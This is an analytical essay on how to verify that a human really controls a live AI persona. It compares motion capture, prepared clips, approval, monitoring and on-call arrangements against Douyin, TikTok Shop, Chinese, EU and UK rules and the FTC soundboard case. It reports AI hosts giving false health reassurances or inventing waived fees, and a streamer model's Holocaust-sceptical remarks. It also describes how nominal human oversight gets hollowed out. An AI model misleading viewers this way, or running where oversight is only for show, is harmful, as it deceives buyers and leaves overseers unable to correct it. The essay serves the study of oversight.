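# Verifying that a human is actually in control of a live AI persona

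## What a live AI persona is and what it means to control one

A live AI persona is a character, voice or account that responds to people in real time and whose words, voice or movements come at least partly from AI. The operator is the company or person that runs the persona and is responsible for it. Some rules and proposals let an operator present such a persona to the public only if a human, called the handler, controls it while it is live. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the handler controls anything, because a persona can look and sound the same whether a skilled performer or nobody is behind it.

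The most visible live AI personas sell goods. In June 2025, a digital double of Luo Yonghao, a Chinese entrepreneur turned livestream salesman, hosted its first stream on Baidu. The stream sold more than 55 million yuan of goods and drew 13 million views, according to *AI数字人*, a news listing on the Chinese technology site DoNews. 东方财富网's *蓝皮书：数字人直播加速普及 AI数字人市场规模达52.4亿元* (2026) reports an industry estimate that the Chinese market for AI "digital humans" grew from 1.02 billion yuan in 2021 to 5.24 billion in 2025.

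Other personas have no body. When a customer rings a shop about a parcel that never came, for example, a synthetic voice may ask for the order number, apologise, and offer or refuse a refund. A persona can also be a social media account on which an AI agent (software that carries out tasks by itself) posts pictures under a character's name and replies to comments. Hu and Freeman (2026), in *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot*, describe such influencers and note that followers' distrust can spread to the human creator, whom they suspect of using the character to hide their own intentions.

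The time a human has varies greatly across these cases, because a reply to a comment can wait ten minutes but a caller will not sit through ten seconds of silence.

Chinese regulators made the basic distinction between kinds of persona in draft rules of April 2026, which cover virtual figures "driven by real humans or computation", in the English wording of CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026). According to the lawyer 黄's guide to the draft for retailers, *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a human-driven figure reproduces a performer's movements and speech in real time through motion capture and voice mapping, while a computer-driven figure follows preset logic or has its behaviour generated by a model. So a persona is human-driven when the handler's own speech, movement or choices determine what it does from moment to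 moment, and computer-driven when software determines this, whether or not a human is watching. These two categories are not enough, because much of what operators can build falls between them.

### One shopping host, five arrangements

Suppose an AI host called Lili sells skin cream on a live stream. A viewer types, "Can I use this while I'm pregnant?" The maker's leaflet tells pregnant customers to ask a doctor first.

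With motion capture, a performer in a studio reads the question and answers it, while software copies her movements on to Lili and perhaps alters her voice. AI supplies only the appearance. The performer decides every word and can change her mind halfway through a sentence.

Instead of a performer, a persona may have a handler who plays prepared clips from a panel. Somebody wrote the words days earlier, possibly with a model's help, and the handler decides which clip to play and when. She can change her choice until she clicks, but after that she can only cut the clip short. If no clip deals with pregnancy, she must stay silent or play something close. "Gentle on all skin types" may be true, but it is false reassurance in answer to a question about pregnancy.

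Under approval, AI drafts each answer and nothing goes out until the handler accepts it. If the model drafts "Yes, it's completely natural," the handler didn't write those words, but she can block them until she presses accept. While she decides, Lili stands smiling in front of a waiting audience, so the operator has a reason to want her to decide quickly.

Under monitoring, Lili answers without a wait while the handler listens with a stop button in reach. The handler hears a bad answer when the viewer does. She can interrupt, or replace the AI and speak herself (a takeover), but she cannot take back what the viewer has already heard. Delaying the broadcast by a few seconds gives an operator some time to act, but it slows the conversation. A language model runs the AI streamer Neuro-sama, and its human creator, Vedal, sometimes appears beside it on stream while it talks for itself. Hu and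 Freeman recount that Twitch temporarily banned Neuro-sama in early 2023 for "hateful conduct" after remarks that included scepticism about the Holocaust. Without a broadcast delay, a person with a stop button could have prevented only the remarks that came after the first.

In the last arrangement, the human is on call and nobody watches Lili. The software alerts a handler when it cannot deal with something, or somebody logs in after a viewer complains. Until the handler takes over, the human decides nothing, and the correction may arrive after the viewer has bought the cream and left. It may also never arrive, because the model can answer the pregnancy question fluently and the software may not detect a problem.

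Engineers have long used scales like this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading companies' AI agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a current version with five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. These names can mislead anyone checking a live persona. The "approver" steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action, and so is closer to the human on call than to a handler who approves every line. The "observer" can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch, which is the weakest form of monitoring.

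Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the model's capabilities. An operator could move Lili from approval to monitoring overnight, with the same model, voice and face, and the audience could not tell. Feng and colleagues also leave open how an agent can reliably identify which actions are consequential enough to need a human, and the on-call arrangement depends entirely on that.

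### Four conditions of control

A handler may have less control than the arrangement allows. For example, a monitor who knows the product and has a fifteen-second broadcast delay may catch more problems than an approver who has two seconds to review each line. A handler controls a persona when she knows what is happening, can change the output in time, has the authority to change it, and would do so when it matters.

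A handler can easily lack the knowledge she needs to control a persona. Lili's handler may read every draft and still not know what is in the cream, so she does not realize that the sentence about pregnancy is wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), in which computer scientists, lawyers and psychologists try to define when oversight works, calls the necessary knowledge "epistemic access". The overseer does not need to know everything, but she must know enough to spot the risk and to know what would stop it.

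Controlling a live persona requires being able to intervene in time. Suppose the synthetic voice on a support line tells a caller that the company has waived a fee, which it hasn't, and the supervisor's transcript runs four seconds late. By the time she has read the claim, the caller has said thank you and hung up. Her button for intervening works, but she can no longer use it to correct the claim during the call.

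A handler can have a delete button and still lack the authority to use it. Suppose the handler of the social account sees the agent post a joke about a flood that has just killed people. She is technically able to delete it, but her agency's contract lets only the client's marketing team withdraw posts, so she writes an email instead. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases where a person only seems able to influence the system, such as when a stop button is broken or a workplace ignores the human's actions by default. They also point out that authority can be lost in a less obvious way when every override requires a report, because a handler who feels that something is off but cannot say why may let it through.

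The fourth condition concerns the handler herself. She knows the answer about pregnancy is wrong, the button works, and her manager would back her, but she may still not press it because she earns commission on every jar, or just because she is in her sixth hour and her attention has drifted. Sterz and colleagues call the first a problem of "fitting intentions" and the second a problem of "self-control", the ability to settle on a course of action and follow through. Even a well-meaning person can fail in the second way, and their example is overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the same scheme to the design of oversight jobs, says designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests, but suggests that more satisfying work could at least make the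 right intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues also have four conditions but group them differently, placing both time and authority under what they call causal power. Keeping the two separate is useful in practice because they require different evidence. Time can be measured with a stopwatch, while checking authority requires reading the contracts and probably asking what happened to the last person who stopped a stream.

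Sterz and colleagues treat an overseer's effectiveness as a matter of degree, and call her effective when she is effective enough for the setting. A handler who approves Lili's jokes doesn't need to be as effective as one who approves its medical claims.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers had met this problem earlier, in the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments and scholars agreed that humans must keep "meaningful human control", but policy-makers and designers lacked a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from the point that being "in the loop" is not enough, since a person in the loop may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. It proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

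The first is tracking, which means that the system's behaviour has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts on which those reasons bear. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. One of their examples is an image classifier that sorted wolves from huskies very well, but did so by the snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Likewise, a Lili that adds "ask your doctor" to every tenth sentence might give the pregnant viewer the right answer by chance, without tracking anything.

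Tracing requires at least one person among those who design or use the system to understand both what it can do, including its possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this fails with weapons when the programmers know the machine's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the machine. The same could happen in shopping. The vendor's engineers might know that the model makes up reassurances about ingredients but regard sales claims as the merchant's responsibility, while the merchant accepts that responsibility but believes the model only repeats the leaflet.

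Tracking, like the fourth condition above, is about what would have happened in other circumstances. Tracing overlaps with the requirement of knowledge but adds an awareness of being answerable, and a handler could meet all four conditions without that awareness. The main difference is in when and where control has to be exercised. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that control need not be direct, or close in time to the outcome, and that the reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers or of legislators. On their account, a carefully built Lili that answers only a narrow range of questions could be under meaningful human control at four in the morning with everybody asleep. It would fail the four conditions because it has no handler. An operator with a duty to have a human in control live cannot meet that duty by showing that the system was well designed.

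The handler who lets the pregnancy answer run because it sells raises a harder disagreement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is culpable. Sterz and colleagues would call a person with such intentions an ineffective overseer. I don't think either side is mistaken, since a court could hold the handler culpable even though the handler fails to protect the viewers who rely on them.

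If a rule requires a handler in order to protect the public, it has to use the second reading and define "when it matters" by harm to the audience rather than loss to the operator.

### Identity, faces, labels and liability

Operators can produce several kinds of evidence that seem to show control but don't, including a verified identity. Beijing Municipal Government's *Digital Humans Now Permitted for Commercial Shows* (2026) reports that on 11 June 2026 a Beijing development zone gave Yuri, an AI-powered virtual idol, a "Digital Artist Card" and a certificate for a pilot scheme on commercial performances. Such a card identifies a character but doesn't show who, if anyone, is controlling it during a given performance. Checking the handler's passport would establish who she is, but not whether she is controlling Yuri at the time.

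A human face on screen is even weaker evidence that a human is in control. The streaming company Huya has a system that turns a single photograph into a host that can chat, sing and comment on games around the clock, according to DoNews' *场景喂出来的数字人，谁做得更稳、更真、更活？* (2026). A human can also control a nonhuman figure. In one of the Neuro-sama streams that Hu and Freeman illustrate, the figure that looks like a girl is the AI, and the human is the turtle on its head.

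Labels identify what the audience is looking at. The Chinese draft would require the words "digital human" on screen for as long as a persona appears, and by 黄's account its definition covers both human-driven and computer-driven figures. A motion-capture performer and an unattended model would therefore carry the same label, which may be good disclosure but would not help a viewer tell them apart.

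Liability is the hardest of the four to distinguish from control, because people say "she's in control" when they mean "she'll pay for it". 三湘都市报's *AI数字人“亲测有效”？* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on AI figures that pose as doctors to sell contact lenses and medicated plasters, cites experts who advise holding the real people behind them accountable. Those people should be accountable, but they may never have heard the claims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of civil liability require only a fairly simple causal link, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A merchant can therefore owe damages for a sentence that no one at the firm chose, heard or could have stopped.

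Naming a handler as the responsible person does not give her control either. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than people who had one. Real control does not remove the legal risk. 黄 assigns the highest risk to interactive 3D figures that have a real person's likeness and a human driving them.

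### Two hard cases

Suppose the operator replaces the avatar with a hired presenter who reads aloud on camera whatever a model writes on her screen. Researchers have run experiments on people in this position. The presenter's face, voice and identity are real, but this is still a live AI persona because the words come from AI. Is she in control of it?

She is physically better placed than any approver to stop the persona, because she speaks every word herself and can stop in the middle of one. What she knows depends on how far ahead she can read and whether she understands the product. Whether she is in control depends mainly on the other two conditions. If she may depart from the script, and would do so on reaching "completely natural", then this is a form of approval in which she accepts words by saying them. If the operator fines her for departing from it, or if she has settled into reading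 without listening to herself, then the persona is computer-driven and she only supplies the voice.

The other case is a handler who worked under approval for a month and rejected nothing because nothing was wrong. Her override rate, the share of AI outputs that a handler changes, blocks or interrupts, is zero. A colleague who accepted every line while watching television also has a rate of zero, and their records could be identical even though only the first handler was in control.

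Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell a puzzle from the theory of knowledge that closely fits these two. Someone watching a Wimbledon final leaves the room, comes back to see Federer serving for the match, and switches off, sure that he has won. In fact, rain had stopped play and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final. Play later resumed, and Federer did win. The viewer's belief was true, but it was not knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. The colleague with the television was right about every line in the same way. She would also have accepted the line about pregnancy, but nobody could learn that from a month in which the model never wrote it, so a good handler can be told from an idle one only when something is wrong.

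## What the rules demand of the human

To prove that a handler was in control, an operator first has to find out what kind of control the rule requires. Several rules require only something like a registered name, a natural voice or a label on the screen, even though they seem to require a human at the controls. An auditor can test compliance only after restating the rule as a claim that could be false and that specifies a person, an action, a time and a record. Lili, the AI host who sells skin cream, is a good test case because the same stream can comply with one rule and break another.

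### Douyin's real person

The plainest requirement is in the eleven rules on AI-generated content that Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese short-video app, published on 9 May 2023. According to Pandaily's *ByteDance’s Douyin Releases 11 Regulations about AIGC on Its Platform*, anyone who streams with a virtual character must register the character and verify their own identity. The character must also be "driven by a real person" who interacts with viewers live, and may not be driven entirely by AI. Dao Insights' *Douyin tasks creators with labelling AI-driven content* describes the requirement similarly.

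Having a real person as the driver and merely not leaving all the driving to AI are different standards. A motion-capture performer meets both, and a Lili who streams overnight while a technician sleeps near a phone meets neither. A handler who approves each drafted answer stops the character from being fully AI-driven, but it would be odd to call her the driver when the model wrote the sentence. A handler with a panel of prepared clips does choose every utterance in real time, though from speech that somebody recorded days earlier. (US telemarketing regulators had to deal with the same technique in call centres.)

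A cautious operator would take the stricter standard and test whether the verified person's own speech, movements or choices determined what the character did the whole time it was live. The performer passes, and the handler with the clips probably does. A handler who only approves what the character does is a doubtful case. One who only monitors it fails, because she determines nothing until she interrupts.

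Douyin's registration and real-name checks happen before the stream, so they show who is answerable but not who controls the persona during it. Neither account of the rules mentions a duty to prove who was in control. The penalties are also vague. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok sister app Douyin issues new rules for AI-generated content* reports that Douyin warned it would "severely penalise" violations and made publishers responsible for the consequences of AI content, however they generated it.

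It is harder to establish whether the rule still stands. Douyin does not appear to have withdrawn or replaced it, but the market has grown in a way that is hard to reconcile with it. Social Media Today, citing the magazine Sixth Tone, reports that more than 993,000 digital avatar companies are registered in China and describes characters that can stream around the clock. This suggests weak enforcement or a generous reading of "driven", but it doesn't prove either, since such companies can also sell to other platforms. Luo Yonghao's digital double, for example, debuted on Baidu.

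Douyin has punished virtual humans for their content, regardless of who or what controlled them. In March 2024, Yicai reported that the platform would erase followers and ban accounts over videos in which, for example, virtual foreigners said they wanted to marry a Chinese citizen. 黄 advises retailers who use digital humans on another company's platform to check that platform's entry rules for AI content. Anyone using a computer-driven host on Douyin would be wise to get the platform's current position in writing.

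### TikTok Shop's real voice

TikTok Shop, the shopping service of Douyin's sister app, requires hosts to talk to viewers in real time, in speech or sign language. PPC Land (2026) reports that on 23 May 2026 the service published requirements for videos and livestreams in its US Academy, where it explains its policies to sellers. They apply to merchants and to creators who promote other people's products on commission. Hosts may not use "non-real-time verbal interaction such as AI-generated voices", as quoted by Social Media Today, nor may they use recordings or radio. Animated figures may not cover more than half of the screen.

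The document also has a "last updated" date of 1 November 2024, and PPC Land notes that this makes it unclear which provisions are new. A seller facing a penalty for a stream in early 2026 would need to know which ones are.

TikTok's wording combines two questions, whether the speech is happening now and whether a human is producing it. A model that answers a viewer's question within a second is speaking in real time in any ordinary sense, but TikTok lists AI voices as an example of speech that isn't. An operator would be unwise to build a business on the argument that a responsive AI voice counts as real-time speech.

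Whether Lili complies with TikTok's rule is poor evidence of whether a human controls her. A motion-capture performer complies if she uses her own voice and Lili fills no more than half of the picture, but it is unclear whether she still complies if software alters her voice. Prepared clips break the rule because they are recordings. Having a handler approve each line also breaks it, even if the handler spends a full minute on every one, because a synthetic voice reads the lines out. The hired presenter who recites whatever a model writes on her screen complies, although she may control nothing. The rule does have a practical advantage, since a moderator can sometimes recognize a synthetic voice by listening but can never tell that way who chose the words.

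One provision does concern the host's presence. Anyone who steps away from a stream, even briefly, should use a "Pause LIVE" function that blurs the picture and mutes the sound. PPC Land explains this as a way to keep stray conversations off the air, but it also means a host can't leave a product and a microphone running unattended.

TikTok's penalties are much more definite than Douyin's. TikTok can assign violation points, remove content, restrict commission or ban the account. Violations also count towards a seller's or creator's health rating, which determines access to some features. Sellers can appeal, though the policy gives no processing times. A lot of money is involved, as PYMNTS's *TikTok Shop Bans AI Voices From Livestreams* cites a projection of $23.4 billion in US sales for TikTok Shop in 2026.

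The ban surprised Social Media Today because TikTok had promoted its AI avatars in 2024 partly by promising that they could broadcast on a brand's behalf. PPC Land's explanation is that TikTok now distinguishes AI tools that help produce content from AI voices that replace a live presenter.

### China's national rules: label, correct, answer for it

Chinese law on livestream e-commerce doesn't require a human to control an AI host. The Measures for the Supervision and Administration of Livestream E-commerce came into force on 1 February 2026. *China Stiffens Oversight of USD644 Billion Livestream E-Commerce Sector* (Zhang, 2026) reports that they regulate AI hosts for the first time, in a market with more than 4.5 trillion yuan of transactions a year. Article 37 lets an operator sell through an AI-generated figure if it labels the figure and keeps reminding viewers that AI generated it. If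 the figure breaks the law, the operator that manages or uses it is liable.

Under article 8, a platform must verify the identity of a livestream studio's operator and repeat the check at least every six months. The platform must also require the operator to supply each presenter's verified name, identity number, usual address and contact details before that presenter's first stream. Article 28 requires the operator to send verified presenter details again before every broadcast.

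Article 2 defines a presenter as a natural person who promotes goods directly to the public. The performer who speaks as Lili arguably fits that definition. A handler who only approves drafts probably doesn't, and if a model runs the stream alone, there is nobody to check.

The same definition causes a problem in article 31, which comes closest to requiring live control. Operators must correct a presenter's slips of the tongue, incomplete statements and improper statements on the spot, and keep a record for at least three years. If Lili wrongly calls the cream "completely natural", a literal reader could argue that this duty doesn't apply because Lili isn't a presenter. A regulator might well reject that argument, and the operator would still be liable for the false claim under article 37.

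The second paragraph of Article 31, which doesn't depend on the definition, requires the operator to manage the studio's interactive content in real time and deal promptly with illegal information. It doesn't require a human to do the managing.

Verification therefore means checking that the label stayed visible, that a person or software managed the interaction as it happened, and that the records exist. An operator could meet these requirements under any of the five arrangements, although with a human only on call it would depend on software to notice the problem. Where no other law sets a penalty, market regulators first order an operator that breaches these duties to correct the fault. They can then fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses or the case is serious. The maximum fine is less than 0.2 per cent of what Luo Yonghao's double sold in its first stream. Separate statutes set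 the penalties for false advertising.

The April 2026 draft on digital virtual humans recognises both human and computer driving, but it wouldn't close the gap. Han Kun Law Offices, a Chinese firm, explains that a business using a digital human would owe the same duties of disclosure, content review and emergency response as the company that supplies it. According to 黄, article 15 would require both to use technical tools and human review to look for risks, to employ staff in proportion to their business, and to keep logs. That would involve people in the operation, but one reviewer could monitor many streams without driving any of them. The maximum fine in the draft is 200,000 yuan, according to Mondaq.

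These requirements are not yet binding. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database that tracks regulation, records that the consultation closed on 6 May 2026 and that the regulator was processing the comments. The regulator does not appear to have issued a final version since.

### The takeover duty that disappeared

In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on AI services that simulate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. When a user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm, article 11 would have required a human to take over the conversation and the provider to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) describes the draft in the same way.

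An auditor could have tested this rule with a log showing when the user wrote the message, when a person entered the conversation, and what that person did. Article 22 also required providers to cover human takeovers in their safety assessments.

The regulator and four other agencies dropped the duty from the final measures, which they issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July. In City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, article 13 requires the provider to intervene with necessary measures, such as offering help, and to contact the guardian or emergency contact promptly. It doesn't mention a human taking over. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the same duties. A model could offer the help and software could send the message, so a provider may be able to comply without any employee reading the conversation.

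The drafters loosened the duty by dropping the human takeover, but they also extended it to more situations. Providers must now intervene and call the emergency contact when a user faces serious financial loss, whereas the draft reserved that call mainly for suicide, self-harm and similar extremes. The drafters may have dropped the takeover because the services are so large, though this is a guess. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* puts the monthly users of Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, at roughly 345 million in March 2026, and those of its rival Qwen at around 166 million. Most of them presumably wanted an assistant and not a companion, but with so many users, even rare crises would have required trained people on shift at all hours.

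Both companies shut down their user-built personas around the day the measures took effect, and Tencent had done the same on Yuanbao two weeks earlier. ByteDance redirected Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app.

The measures exclude customer service and other tools that involve no sustained emotional interaction, so they don't cover the voice on the refund line and very likely don't cover Lili. Providers that refuse to correct a violation, or commit a serious one, face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if someone's life or health suffers.

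### European and British law

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their use, so an avatar's appearance matters little. Article 14 applies only to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. It therefore covers a synthetic interviewer that screens job applicants, but normally not a shopping host.

The maker of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 also requires the company using the system to give this job to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

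These provisions come close to the conditions of knowledge, time and authority, but they concern what the overseer is *able* to do. Article 14 does not generally require her to read each sentence before the applicant hears it. Monitoring could therefore comply if she could still interrupt in time to help.

As adopted, the Act made article 14 binding from 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so an operator should check the date in the Act's current consolidated text.

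Data protection law has a stricter test for whether a human took part. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That gives companies a reason to add a human for show. European data protection authorities anticipated this, so a token gesture doesn't count under their guidelines. The human must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data.

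The EU Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay, and a bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, companies could avoid the protection by dividing the work between them.

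Suppose a lender's synthetic voice recommends refusing a caller's loan, and a handler must approve the refusal. If she approves practically everything, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the model has made the decision. This extends the judgment, which concerned two separate companies. A handler may also reject nothing in a month because nothing was wrong, so a low override rate should prompt a closer look at how she decides but shouldn't settle the matter by itself.

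Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act allows solely automated decisions more freely than EU law does, except when they use sensitive data. In return, a person affected by a significant one must be able to obtain information about it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The refund on a pot of skin cream would rarely be significant under either law.

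The table applies each rule to the five arrangements. The last three rows are for a persona that the rule covers, such as a companion, a job interviewer or a lender's voice.

| Rule | Motion capture | Prepared clips | Approval | Monitoring | Human on call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douyin, 2023 | Yes | Probably | Doubtful | No | No |
| TikTok Shop, 2026 | Yes, in her own voice and on half the screen or less | No | No | No | No |
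| Livestream measures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if software manages the interaction live |
| Virtual human draft (not law) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some human review |
| Human-like AI measures | Yes, with a crisis procedure | Yes, with a crisis procedure | Yes, with a crisis procedure | Yes, with a crisis procedure | Yes, with a crisis procedure |
| AI Act, article 14 | Probably not covered if AI only animates | Probably not covered if AI only animates | Yes | Yes, if she can stop it in time | Doubtful |
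| "Meaningful" involvement in a decision | Yes | Yes | Only if she really weighs it | Doubtful | No |

### Should a rule require live control?

The best reason to require live human control is that some mistakes can't be undone. If a persona wrongly says a cream is safe in pregnancy, a viewer may buy and use it before anybody checks the recording. A handler who can interrupt the persona can prevent that harm, which a label or a lawsuit would not.

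But a human driver is only one way to prevent errors, and not obviously the best. Article 31 of the livestream measures exists because human presenters make mistakes too. A model that refuses every medical question may well make fewer dangerous claims than a performer working on commission in the sixth hour of a stream. Comparing error rates between human-driven and computer-driven hosts selling the same goods would do a lot to settle this. Without that comparison, the argument supports having a qualified person approve health claims and similarly risky statements, but gives little reason to have a human perform low-risk material such as jokes.

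Accountability is a weaker reason, because legislators can assign it without requiring control. Article 37 already makes the operator liable for its AI host. China's Supreme People's Court added guidelines in September 2026, and Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that AI providers can be liable if they learn that their system has generated content that infringes somebody's rights and fail to act in time. Users who deliberately induce a system to produce such harmful content can be liable too. A named handler adds little except a person whom the operator may find it convenient to blame.

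The case for relying on labels and liability alone is good where the harm is large, provable and reparable with money. It is much weaker where a persona misleads thousands of people about a cheap product, since few of them will sue and some will never find out. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, told Xinhua, "We cannot expect every consumer to become an expert at spotting deception." He was arguing for legal protection in general, but the remark also counts against relying on a label to protect consumers. A provider that becomes liable only after being told of a problem has no particular reason to listen to the stream.

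Authenticity is the reason that most clearly calls for a performer. People watch a live stream partly because somebody is there, and TikTok Shop's guidance, as PPC Land describes it, treats showing the host's face as a way to build a stronger connection. An off-camera approver doesn't provide that. The usual reply is that viewers can decide for themselves if the operator tells them what they are watching. But China's proposed "digital human" label would be the same for a performer and an unattended model. Two labels would answer most of the authenticity argument without banning anything, although somebody would still have to verify which one a stream deserved.

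Verification reduces performers' privacy, and many of them may have chosen a virtual figure because they don't want strangers to know who they are. Under article 9 of the livestream measures, platforms already send presenters' names, identity numbers and usual addresses to provincial regulators every January and July. Article 25 also requires individuals who run their own studio, but don't have to register a business, to publish their contact details and actual business address on their account page. If they stream from home, that could be their home address.

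Motion capture also records the performer's face, voice and movements. 黄 thinks such data very likely count as sensitive when companies use them to build a digital human, so the performer must give separate consent. According to Han Kun, the April draft would oblige the operator to retire the digital human if she withdrew that consent. Requiring operators to prove live control with recordings of the performer would create more such data. A check could instead confirm that a person is present without identifying them, but neither Douyin's registration nor the national identity checks work that way.

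A ban on synthetic voices also excludes people who need one. A seller with motor neurone disease who can no longer speak might type her answers for a device to read out. She chooses every word as the conversation happens, so she has as much control as a motion-capture performer. TikTok's published alternatives are speech and sign language, and she may be unable to sign. Neither PPC Land nor Social Media Today reports an exemption. TikTok could fix this by asking who chose the words, but then it could no longer judge a stream by its sound. It could also keep the ban and approve such sellers individually.

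The remaining argument is that requiring a performer limits how many personas an operator can run, because a performer can be in only one conversation at a time. Keeping Lili live for all 168 hours of a week takes more than four people working forty hours each. Social Media Today guesses that TikTok acted because some brands were streaming repetitive AI messages all day and putting viewers off.

A limit that works through labour costs is harder on small sellers than on large ones. PPC Land points out that large merchants may have studios and professional equipment, while small sellers often rely on text-to-speech and recorded explanations because these are cheap. A woman who makes soap at home can't hire the four performers that a chain of shops can. If the problem is too many hours of dull streaming, a platform could cap each verified seller's hours, which it can count without knowing who,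 if anyone, controls the persona.

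## The telemarketing exemption that relied on a live human

Unlike a performer, someone who plays recordings can hold several conversations at once. American telemarketers were exploiting this years before software could hold a conversation by itself. They used soundboard technology, which lets a call agent listen to the customer and answer by clicking on recorded clips. If no clip fits, the agent can speak live. In 2009, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices telemarketing in the United States, decided that such calls were not robocalls because a human was in control of them, but they reversed that position in 2016.

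The clips were recordings of people, not AI, but a soundboard agent does the same job as the handler who plays Lili's prepared clips from a panel. According to National Law Review's *FTC’s Decision Treating Soundboard Calls as Robocalls Remains Undisturbed. What Comes Next?* (2019), the panels had keys for "exactly" and "yeah", and even for a recorded statement that the agent was a real person using audio clips. Call centres had legitimate reasons to like the technology besides saving money. The appeals judges in the D.C. Circuit's *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) noted that clips deliver legal disclaimers accurately and give work to people whom customers would struggle to understand because of an accent or a disability.

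### Why FTC staff allowed it

Some telemarketers used machines that dialled several numbers for each agent and hung up when too many people answered. In 2003 the FTC responded by amending its Telemarketing Sales Rule to give telemarketers two seconds after the customer's greeting to connect an agent. In 2008 it also banned sales calls that deliver "a prerecorded message" unless the customer has agreed to them in writing. It reasoned that a sales call could be far more intrusive "when there is no human being on the other end of the line".

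Call Assistant, a telemarketing company, asked FTC staff whether the ban covered its soundboard calls. The staff's reply of 11 September 2009, available in full in Offshore Outsourcing & Scammer's *FTC Statement Virtual Voice Technology*, repeats the company's account of how a call works. The agent hears the customer's greeting and either speaks or presses a button to play a clip. The agent then listens to the answer and chooses again, and can cut off any clip. A single agent stays on for the whole call, hears every word the customer says and determines the response.

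Based on that description, staff concluded that the ban did not apply because these calls, unlike robocalls, had "a live agent who controls the content and continuity of what is said". The agent could use words recorded months earlier, as long as a person chose them in response to the customer.

Staff also used a second test. They described the banned calls as ones that don't allow interaction "virtually indistinguishable" from a call with a live operator, and they quoted the FTC's 2008 remark that it might consider an exemption if recordings became good enough to pass for a human. So the letter depended both on who controlled the call and on how the call seemed to the customer. In 2009 only a human could keep up that sort of conversation, so any call that seemed live had a human in control, but that is no longer true.

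The opinion applied only if the company's practices matched its description of them. Staff had not checked this, and FTC regulations did not require them to, as the D.C. Circuit later pointed out. In the letter, staff also did not ask Call Assistant to keep or submit any records.

### What staff found by 2016

Customers began to complain to the FTC that the recorded replies in soundboard calls did not answer their questions, that no human came on the line when they asked for one, and that some calls ended when they asked something. FTC staff also gathered evidence that some companies "routinely" had one agent conduct separate conversations with several customers at once. Call Assistant had publicly mentioned this as an advantage of its technology. When customers sued, companies that worked this way cited the 2009 letter in their defence.

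Handling several calls at once would explain much of what customers complained about. Suppose an agent has three calls open and two customers ask a question within the same five seconds. One hears a clip that fits, while the other hears "I understand" or silence. If either asks for a real person, the agent can still break in, as the 2009 letter required, but has a reason not to, because speaking to one customer means neglecting the other two calls.

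In February 2016, representatives of a trade group acknowledged to FTC staff that agents frequently handled several calls at once. A trade group representative also told staff that no call centre would use soundboard if the FTC enforced a limit of one call per agent, because it "would not be cost effective". The equipment was therefore worth buying only if it reduced the human attention given to each call, and the exemption depended on that attention.

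FTC staff withdrew the 2009 letter on 10 November 2016, effective 12 May 2017. They explained that they had thought of soundboard as a substitute for the agent's own voice, and a person speaking in their own voice can hold only one conversation at a time. Because of that limit, each customer had been assured of an agent's time without any rule requiring it. Staff had still required a human but allowed a technology that let one agent handle several calls at once.

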